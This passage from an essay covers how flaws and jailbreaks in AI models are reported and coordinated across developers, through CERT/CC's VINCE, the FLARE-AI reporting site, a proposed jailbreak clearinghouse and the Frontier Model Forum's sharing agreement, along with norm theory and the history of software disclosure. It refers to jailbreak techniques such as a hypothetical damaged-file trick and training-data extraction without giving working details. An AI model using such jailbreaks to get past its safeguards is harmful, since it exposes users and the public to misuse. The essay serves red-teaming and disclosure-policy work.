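Computer security already has coordinators that do part of the judge's job. CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that normally publishes flaws after 45 days, has brought finders and vendors together since 1988. It runs a platform called VINCE, where a case goes through these steps:

1. The finder fills in a form with 13 required fields. She can remain anonymous, and she states whether she has published the flaw or plans to.
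2. Specialists review the report and decide whether to take the case. For AI flaws, they work with the university's AI Security Incident Response Team.
3. CERT/CC looks for other vendors whose products share the weakness and tells them about it privately.
4. The vendors prepare fixes during the embargo and can discuss the case with CERT/CC and the finder. CERT/CC can change the publication date, for example if attackers are already using the flaw.
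5. CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability note. It can also give the flaw a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.

A lone tester is more likely to skip the search for other affected vendors than any other step. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, says in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that someone who finds a flaw in one system usually isn't checking whether others share it.

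A vulnerability note is also a modest record of vendors' conduct. It lists the vendors that CERT/CC contacted and whether each has said the flaw affects it, so readers can see which ones never answered. But CERT/CC can't award damages, and a note about one flaw doesn't show how a vendor usually treats testers.

### FLARE-AI

Few people who find flaws in AI models use this system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Only three let people report anonymously. Nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields.

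A developer can have a process for handling flaw reports and still not warn its rivals. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects them. The finder has to warn them instead, and contacting a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

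Their remedy is FLARE-AI, an open-source website that can send one report to many recipients. It builds on a 2025 proposal by Longpre and Appel for a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to everyone affected. Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, nine of them from AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Reporters wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw.

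The website therefore has up to 30 questions, six of them required, and shows people only the ones that apply to their case. Ines would first say whether the flaw she had found had already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it and whether it involved child sexual abuse material. The site asks the last question because merely possessing such material can be illegal, so it directs people to the authorities instead of accepting the material. She would then name the affected models, describe the flaw and choose from a list of suggested recipients. She could also download the report and send it herself.

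There is little evidence yet of how well FLARE-AI works. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed problems such as confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. When FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration in July 2026, it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. VINCE is now one of its routes for delivering reports. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether the system leads to more reports or faster responses.

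FLARE-AI doesn't keep the reports it sends. This protects reporters and gives hackers less to steal, but the site therefore can't show how a developer treated the last ten people who contacted it. A database that receives the reports could keep such a history if it also recorded what happened afterwards.

### A clearinghouse and an agreement among developers

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a more ambitious coordinator for jailbreaks. Their clearinghouse would verify submitters' identities, accept reports all year and grade them against a rubric written with the developers' help. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Developers could share fixes through it, including collections of jailbreaks for training their filters. Once the embargo ended, the finder could publish with credit and receive a bounty paid from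 the developers' contributions.

The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. This is the closest any of these schemes comes to the law merchant's records. A new tester could look up how long A usually takes to fix a jailbreak before deciding whether to wait. The public could also compare companies without seeing a working jailbreak.

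The largest developers already have a private, voluntary agreement to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed it in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had already helped alert researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

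The Forum has published few details of how members use the agreement. In February 2026 it reported that they had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, but its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* gives no numbers. In May it added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but didn't name any. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the channel. An online forum comment titled *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

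Citing Bloomberg, the commentary *Frontier Model Forum* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models. All three lose from such copying, so they have an obvious reason to cooperate. It is less clear whether one company would tell another about a jailbreak that embarrassed them both.

The agreement also does little for testers or the public. Only members receive the information, and they may use it only for the purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). These include improving safeguards, evaluations and incident response, but not warning the public. Even if the members were always honest with each other, Ines still wouldn't know which of them treated testers well.

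### One flaw, three developers

Ines's damaged-file trick works on models from A, B and C. Suppose she tells only A, which fixes the flaw after 21 days. B's own staff find it on day 100 and C's on day 150. The three companies are exposed for a combined 271 days.

Now suppose she sends her report to a coordinator, which spends five days reproducing the trick and testing it on other models. It then tells all three companies and sets day 45 for publication. A again needs 21 days, so its fix arrives on day 26. B finishes on day 40. C doesn't reply. On day 45 the coordinator announces the flaw, reports what A and B did about it and says that C never replied, but keeps the method secret. C's customers complain, and C fixes the flaw on day 70.

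| | Ines tells only A | A coordinator tells all three |
|---|---|---|
| A fixes the flaw | Day 21 | Day 26 |
| B fixes the flaw | Day 100 | Day 40 |
| C fixes the flaw | Day 150 | Day 70 |
| Total days of exposure | 271 | 136 |

With these invented dates, the coordinator halves the total exposure, although A's users wait five days longer. If C's customers don't care and C still takes until day 150, the total is 216, so most of the benefit depends on C responding to the publicity.

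Ines could also contact all three companies herself, but she might have to manage three embargoes. A might announce its fix on day 21 and mention damaged files, which would give attackers an idea to try on B and C. A coordinator can ask A to wait. Coordination is easier for a model that runs on the company's own servers than for ordinary software, because A can change a filter without sending customers a patch for attackers to study. It is harder when the company has released the model for anyone to download, since no fix will reach every copy.

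### Why a developer might stay out

A company can refuse to join a clearinghouse, and one that treats testers badly has the most to hide. If most of its rivals join, its refusal will look suspicious, much as silence does when the public knows that a test took place. But people can infer very little from a refusal if only one or two companies have joined.

CERT/CC's method depends less on the vendor's consent, because CERT/CC can publish a note about a vendor that ignores it. But if Ines signed an NDA to join A's private bounty, her report may never reach the coordinator.

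Developers may also worry that a government will use what they share against them. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a duty to report to regulators. Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House (2026) launched in July 2026, already faces this problem. It collects reports of software flaws found by AI and sends some of them to VINCE. In *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the law firm K&L Gates advises companies to consider confidentiality and possible regulatory use before sharing anything, because official guidance hasn't yet settled these questions. Protecting such reports from regulators might encourage developers to be honest with each other, but it would also keep the government from learning about some dangerous flaws.

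A company, C, could join and receive warnings without ever contributing any. A coordinator can't easily shut C out the way the steelmaker Chaparral did with such companies. Withholding warnings about jailbreaks would punish C's users and anyone an attacker might harm with C's model. The coordinator would do better to keep sending the warnings and publish how little C shares.

### Leaks and stored jailbreaks

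Every extra organisation that knows about a flaw can leak it. Suppose each has a 3% chance of leaking during the embargo. If Ines tells only A, the risk of a leak is 3%. If a coordinator and three developers know, the risk is about 11%, and if the coordinator tells a dozen developers, it is about 33%. The coordinator should therefore test which models share the flaw before contacting anyone, even though this delays the warnings by a few days.

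A leak is also hard to punish, because A, B and C can each blame the others. The coordinator could make small changes to each company's copy of the report so that it can trace a leaked copy to the company that received it, but this wouldn't help if an employee described the trick to a friend. If nobody can identify the source, every company has a reason to fix its own model early and to trust the others less next time.

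The coordinator can also leak. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract attackers. It would attract them even more if it included jailbreak collections for training filters, since a thief could steal hundreds of working methods at once. The coordinator could delete each method once every affected developer had a fix, and keep only the dates and results, which are all it needs for a record of conduct. But developers would then lose collections that help them block whole families of attacks.

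### Paying for a coordinator and keeping out junk

Someone also has to pay for secure computers, specialists who can recognise a dangerous answer, and staff to argue with developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want participating developers to pay the bounties. If developers also paid for the staff, the coordinator might hesitate to report an embarrassing delay by its largest contributor, just as an evaluator hesitates to criticise a client. Fixed contributions, committed for several years, would reduce that risk.

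Government money isn't secure either. The American government's contract with MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE system, was hours from expiring in April 2025 when the government extended it. A government might also want to delay publication so that its own hackers could use a flaw.

Coordinators' workloads are growing because AI makes reports so easy to write. HackenProof, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in December 2025 (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). AI now sorts 70% of them without human help. According to El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*, specialists who think FLARE-AI could make AI safer also see challenges in filtering out irrelevant reports and winning the backing of bodies with enough authority to validate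 cases.

Limits on submissions can keep out good reports as well as bad ones. Apple's cap on the number of reports each researcher could submit stopped the Italian start-up Bynario from reporting a serious flaw in macOS. Bynario's chief executive put the flaw's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. Apple has since contacted Bynario.

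Coordinators could also charge a fee for each report. Since October 2026 the team behind Firedancer, a cryptocurrency project, has required researchers to destroy one token of the currency for each report they want considered for a bounty. They lose the token even if a sound report duplicates an earlier one. A deposit would also deter spam, but the coordinator could return it for every honest report, including duplicates.

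Records of testers' past reports would help too. A coordinator could read Ines's report first if her last five had been accurate, and reserve a few places in the queue each week for people with no record. But it would have to know that all six reports came from her. HackerOne, another bounty platform, began requiring researchers to verify their identities in the third quarter of 2026, which makes it harder for someone with a bad record to start again under a new name. Testers who fear a lawsuit may want to stay anonymous, so the coordinator could check their identities and give developers only a permanent pseudonym for each tester.

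### Records that people can game

Once testers and customers judge a developer by its record, the developer will try to improve the record, and the easiest way may not be to treat testers better. Suppose developer A fixes nine easy flaws in 5 days each and a hard one in 100, for an average of 14.5 days. If A can get the hard flaw dismissed as minor, the average falls to 5 days, although its users are worse off. A coordinator that grades flaws itself, perhaps with the Frontier Model Forum's proposed rating system, would make this harder. It should also publish the number of rejected reports and the longest delays, as well as the average.

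Counting reported jailbreaks can make companies that treat testers well look less safe. A company that answers every email and pays well might receive 40 valid reports in a year, while one with no reporting address receives two. The first would look twenty times worse. Readers would also need to know how many people had searched each model for jailbreaks.

Testers can inflate their records by splitting one finding into ten reports. Both sides will also argue over who caused a delay. A developer might blame a tester for leaving out a step, while the tester blames the developer for waiting two weeks to ask about it. If the record shows the date of each message and a short reply from either side, the next tester can decide who was at fault.

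Speed is the easiest measure to game, because a developer can rush out a narrow filter. If the coordinator retests each fix with new disguises and publishes the success rate next to the number of days the fix took, the developer gains little from a poor fix.

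## How disclosure norms form among experts

A public record of how long a company took to fix a flaw will hurt the company only if people agree on how long the fix should have taken. Software vendors and the people who find flaws in their products reached such an agreement over about twenty years, mostly without being legally required to. AI testers and developers still haven't agreed on many points.

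### What makes a practice a norm

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm on the condition that they expect others to follow it and believe that others expect them to follow it too. She calls these empirical and normative expectations, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild*. Wanting to conform isn't enough, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, because people must also believe that others will.

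Suppose Ines, an outside tester, waits ninety days before publishing a finding. She is following a norm if she waits because other testers do and would think badly of her if she didn't. If she waits only because developer A might close her account, she is responding to a threat. If she would wait whatever anyone else did or thought, she is following her own moral rule. Learning that half of all testers now publish within a week would give her a reason to stop waiting only if she was following a norm.

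Bicchieri also argues that a norm can turn a game like the prisoner's dilemma into one where people mainly need to coordinate. In the invented payoff table, cheating a fair partner gave the tester 5 instead of 3 and the developer 10 instead of 6. Suppose their colleagues now disapprove of anyone who cheats a fair partner, and this reduces the payoff from doing so by 3 for the tester and 5 for the developer. Cheating a fair partner then gives the tester only 2 and the developer only 5, so both can be honest even if they never meet again. But if each expects the other to cheat, both still cheat, because nobody disapproves of cheating a partner who cheats.

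### Punishing people who don't punish

A tester who publicly criticizes a developer may lose that developer's next contract, while every other tester benefits if the developer improves. Robert Axelrod, who ran the tit-for-tat tournaments, studied this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986).

His simulation has 20 players. Each in turn can cheat, in which case the cheat gains 3 points and everyone else loses 1. The others each have some chance of seeing it, and anyone who does can punish the cheat, who then loses 9 points while the punisher loses 2. Players differ in boldness (how much risk of being seen they will accept) and vengefulness (how often they punish). After every four rounds, the computer copies the most successful strategies, drops the least successful and makes a few random changes.

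In Axelrod's simulation, punishing a cheat lowers the punisher's own score, so players who leave the punishing to others do better. Vengefulness therefore declines, cheating becomes safe and the norm collapses. Axelrod then added a metanorm, which let players punish anyone they saw failing to punish a cheat. The norm took hold in all five runs of 100 generations each.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran Axelrod's simulation 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. As Axelrod had found, the norm was almost always established after 100 generations, but in the long run it usually collapsed. Once cheating is rare and well hidden, players who ignore it are unlikely to be caught, so players can become less willing to punish it until cheating is advantageous again.

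The result also depends on how severely players treat those who fail to punish. When Galan and Izquierdo cut this penalty to a tenth, along with the points a player loses by imposing it, the norm collapsed quickly. They consider the milder penalty more realistic, since people grumble at a colleague who is late but seldom at the colleagues who didn't complain. Raising the reward for cheating from 3 points to 10 made the norm more stable. It lasted in almost all runs, because more frequent cheating gave players more chances to catch those who ignored cheating.

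In the model, players who often punish cheats are also strict with players who don't punish. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could survive long term without that link. Unequal power is also a problem, because in simulations with a strong group and a weak one, metanorms fail unless the model adds a further layer of punishment.

Although these computer models are simple, AI testing shares their weak point. Testers often criticize developers, but they have less to gain by criticizing another tester who accepted a gag clause or kept quiet about a flaw. Even the evaluators' public letter on minimum terms had no penalty for a signatory who later accepted worse terms.

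### How software security settled on coordinated disclosure

In the early 1990s, people who reported a software flaw often heard nothing back. The vendor had little reason to hurry while its customers didn't know about the flaw. CERT/CC passed reports on to vendors but set no deadline, and finders complained that vendors could stall indefinitely. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people posted the details of flaws, sometimes with code for exploiting them. This practice, called full disclosure, warned users and punished vendors that had ignored a private report, but it also helped attackers.

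Between 2000 and 2002, several people tried to write down when someone who finds a flaw should wait to publish it. In 2000, a hacker with the pseudonym Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that stated the terms of reciprocity in advance. Vendors had five working days to reply, and the finder would normally hold off while the vendor stayed in touch but could publish if it went silent. CERT/CC adopted its 45-day disclosure limit the same year.

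Vendors had complaints too. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called full disclosure "information anarchy" and blamed it for helping the people who wrote worms (programs that spread from computer to computer) such as Code Red. In February 2002 two security specialists, Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal, proposed a disclosure process with duties for both researchers and vendors. They submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, but withdrew it after members objected that rules of conduct were outside the group's scope. Some researchers opposed any wait before publishing, and a new mailing list called Full Disclosure opened that summer.

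Disclosure deadlines later became stricter. When Project Zero started in 2014, it gave every vendor the same 90-day deadline. In January 2015 it published details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix, and Microsoft protested publicly. The next month Project Zero kept the deadline but added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a fix on the way. By 2020 it reported that vendors were fixing almost 98% of the flaws in time.

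Payment for reporting flaws also spread slowly. Netscape offered rewards for flaws in its browser in 1995, but many large vendors still paid nothing when three well-known researchers announced in 2009 that they would give away "no more free bugs". Google began paying for flaws in its Chrome browser in 2010, and Microsoft started a bounty programme in 2013.

### Why vendors and finders changed

Early in this history, finders threatened to publish what they found, which gave vendors a reason not to ignore them. With written deadlines, vendors knew when they had to act to avoid publication. Fixed deadlines also restrained finders, who could no longer claim that any delay justified publishing.

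Market pressure gave vendors another reason to change. The worms of 2001 disrupted many of Microsoft's customers, and in January 2002 Bill Gates told staff to put security ahead of new features. People who found flaws could also sell them to brokers, so vendors that wanted to hear about the flaws first had to offer something in return.

The law at first mostly discouraged people who found security flaws from disclosing them. In 2005 Cisco sued the researcher Michael Lynn after he demonstrated an attack on its routers. It took until 2022 for the American Department of Justice to tell federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Coordinated disclosure was already common by then, so this protection made the norm safer to follow but can't have created it.

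It is hard to say when beliefs about disclosure changed, but the terminology changed in 2010, when Microsoft replaced "responsible disclosure" with "coordinated disclosure". It did so partly because the old term implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible. The new term implied that researchers and vendors shared the work of disclosure.

These causes overlapped, so we can't tell from the history how much each contributed. As a rough comparison, several AI companies more or less follow the security norm for ordinary software flaws but not for jailbreaks, so knowing about the norm evidently isn't enough. Part of the difference is that jailbreaks are harder to fix, but NDAs also remove the threat of public disclosure that influenced software vendors.

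### Are AI evaluators an epistemic community?

In a 1992 article on international cooperation, the political scientist Peter Haas argued that experts come to influence policy when governments face a technical problem they don't understand and turn to what he called an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognized expertise. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, tests for deciding whether a claim is valid, and a policy aim. Haas thought such a community would withdraw from a policy debate if the evidence undermined its causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would continue.

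Government institutes have written down part of what AI evaluators agree on. In 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, its first guide to best practice for outside evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Kenya, Japan and the European Union.

The network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes has since changed its name. Its members clearly value accurate measurement, but it is less clear that evaluators agree on what the measurement is for. The network now emphasizes helping people adopt AI with confidence, while an evaluator who fears that AI could kill everyone might run the same test for a very different reason.

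Evaluators also disagree about causes. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the network's 2025 meeting in San Diego, where members and companies discussed whether evaluations should use risk models but left the question open. A risk model is a theory of how the thing an evaluator measures could lead to real harm, which is very close to what Haas meant by a causal belief.

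Agreement is strongest on tests of validity. The network's members agree that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, explain their methods and make their results repeatable in principle. The guide tells evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, the settings and whether the safeguards were on. It also recommends dividing the questions into separate groups: a few for exploration, about 70–80% for refining the test, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

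The shared policy aim is for governments and businesses to rely on competent outside evaluators, but the network hasn't agreed on what those evaluators should disclose. The San Diego meeting didn't settle the question, and Canada, one of the members, later proposed withholding dangerous details. The guide covers how to choose, design, run and debug an evaluation, but not when to tell a developer or the public about a flaw. It also leaves out red-team testing, the search for ways to attack a system. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network will next focus particularly on AI agents.

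By Haas's standard, evaluators are well on the way to being a community that agrees on how to measure AI systems, but they are much further from agreeing on what to do with the results.

### Recognizing a breach

A standard makes it easier to tell a breach from a difference of opinion. Suppose Ines tries 20 wordings of her jailbreak on the same 30 requests and reports the best result. If every wording really works 10% of the time, the best-scoring one will appear to work about 21% of the time by chance. Without an agreed rule, A may suspect her of exaggerating, while she thinks she has reported her best method.

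Under the guide's rule, she would choose a wording on one set of requests and measure it on another. The inflated rate would then fall to about 10% on average. The guide wasn't written for jailbreaks, but jailbreak tests can contain the same statistical mistake as the tests it covers. If testers and developers adopted the rule, A could ask which requests she had used to choose the wording and check the answer against her logs. Asking a developer the same question would reveal whether it had tuned its filter on the test requests and then advertised the result.

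But a standard for measurement doesn't establish when a delay becomes stalling. If A asks for another ninety days to fix a jailbreak, one tester may consider this normal and another an outrage. A can't be sure which response to expect, and neither tester can count on colleagues for support.

### Shared funders and shared blind spots

Experts who know each other well can agree on standards more easily, but they can also make the same mistakes. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement to do as much good as possible), the long-term future and risks to human survival have merged into one AI safety community. Its members build it through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations,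 where their ideas influence decisions about AI.

Ahmed and colleagues define an epistemic community by its shared values and methods of producing knowledge, a looser definition than Haas's. They also write about AI safety as a whole, and some evaluators, including many government staff and security specialists, may have little to do with that movement.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* details these links. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which has strong ties to effective altruism, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving and other organisations close to effective altruism. Paul Christiano, who once worked at OpenAI, founded the organisation that METR grew out of and later became head of safety at CAISI,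 the government tester. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the publication is criticising a network it belongs to.

These links could lead several evaluators to miss the same flaw. Suppose three evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. But if one flaw in ten is of a type that none of them has learned to look for, each could still miss 20% of flaws overall, while all three would miss the same flaw about 10% of the time. Three clean reports would then be much weaker evidence than if the mistakes were independent.

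A shared outlook can also produce false alarms. Transformer cites researchers who warn that a small group of overlapping authors, already worried about rogue AI, may read too much into a model's odd behaviour.

The other danger is that people protect their friends. An evaluator may hesitate to accuse a former colleague of hiding a finding, or to criticize a developer where she hopes to work next. Neither work proves that evaluators have covered for each other. Transformer's sources say people generally handle such conflicts in good faith, although the appearance of a conflict remains.

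Close ties also have advantages. Few people have the necessary skills, and those who already know each other can start work without long checks. Transformer also quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, on how slow academic review is; even the fastest conferences take about three months. News of bad conduct spreads faster in a small community, but this may not strengthen a norm if people become less willing to speak up. For example, if close ties raise the chance that someone notices a breach from 30% to 60%, but lower the chance that she then complains from 50% to 20%, the chance of a complaint falls from 15% to 12%.

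Research on AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination, is insular too. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 conference papers on safety and ethics from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-author links stayed within one field. But 51% of the authors in that network had worked on topics from both fields, so the two may be less separate than the first figure suggests. The study also left out preprints, where much of the work on AI safety appears.

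Outsiders could help with both problems. An ethics researcher may look for harms that a safety evaluator wouldn't think of, and someone with different funders and friends has less to lose by calling attention to a breach.

### What hosts and red teams owe each other

Conventional security has a more complete set of duties that AI testing could adopt. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) compare AI red-teaming with cybersecurity red-teaming and argue that it should become a branch of that older field. In cybersecurity, a red team imitates an attacker, and the host is the organisation under test. Several of the researchers work at the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC, so they know the cybersecurity model well and have a professional interest in extending it.

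The table lists the duties they describe for each side. The last column compares these duties with the practices of AI testers and developers in 2026.

| Subject | Host's duty | Red team's duty | Position in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the test | State the scope, the threats and the results it wants | Advise from experience, then follow the rules | Common in contracts, though Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about scope |
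| Legal protection | Protect good-faith testing | Act in good faith and stay within the limits | Safe harbours are spreading, but may not cover jailbreaks |
| Publication | Allow it after a grace period | Report under the agreed disclosure policy | Unsettled; some bounty terms give no end date |
| Severity | Work with the team on a remedy | Demonstrate the flaw and argue fairly for its importance | Rating scales are still drafts |
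| Other affected companies | Settle who will tell them, and report progress | Tell them if that is its job; otherwise consider asking about progress | Mostly unsettled |

Sinha and colleagues argue that leading AI developers' terms of use often fail to protect good-faith research, and that researchers often skip standard disclosure steps or test for unrealistic threats. Published papers also suggest that AI testers pay less attention to agreeing on rules than conventional red teams do. In a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on conventional red-teaming, none of the AI papers reported the planning stage, when the host and the team normally agree on rules. Teams may have done the planning without writing about it.

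Other researchers want separate disclosure centres and bounties for AI, because they think the rules used in software security would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the model or the software around it. This is a good argument for testing the whole system, but a less convincing one for using the same publication rules, since the finder of an ordinary software flaw, unlike the finder of a model flaw, can usually expect a complete fix.

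The security field has some experience with flaws that nobody can fully repair, such as Spectre, a family of weaknesses in computer processors. Manufacturers block particular attacks where they can and add other defences to make the rest harder to carry out. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an unfixable AI weakness as a class, and each specific way of exploiting it as a separate flaw. Ines's damaged-file trick could then have its own deadline, even if A had no general fix for disguised requests. Sinha and colleagues also expect some AI flaws to need longer embargoes and more coordination, but don't propose a number of days.

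The duty to warn other companies needs the most improvement. After researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract a model's training data, OpenAI patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this. Yet they ask the red team only to consider checking on the host's progress when the host has agreed to warn others. Under a stronger norm, the team would check on an agreed date and tell a coordinator if the host had warned nobody.
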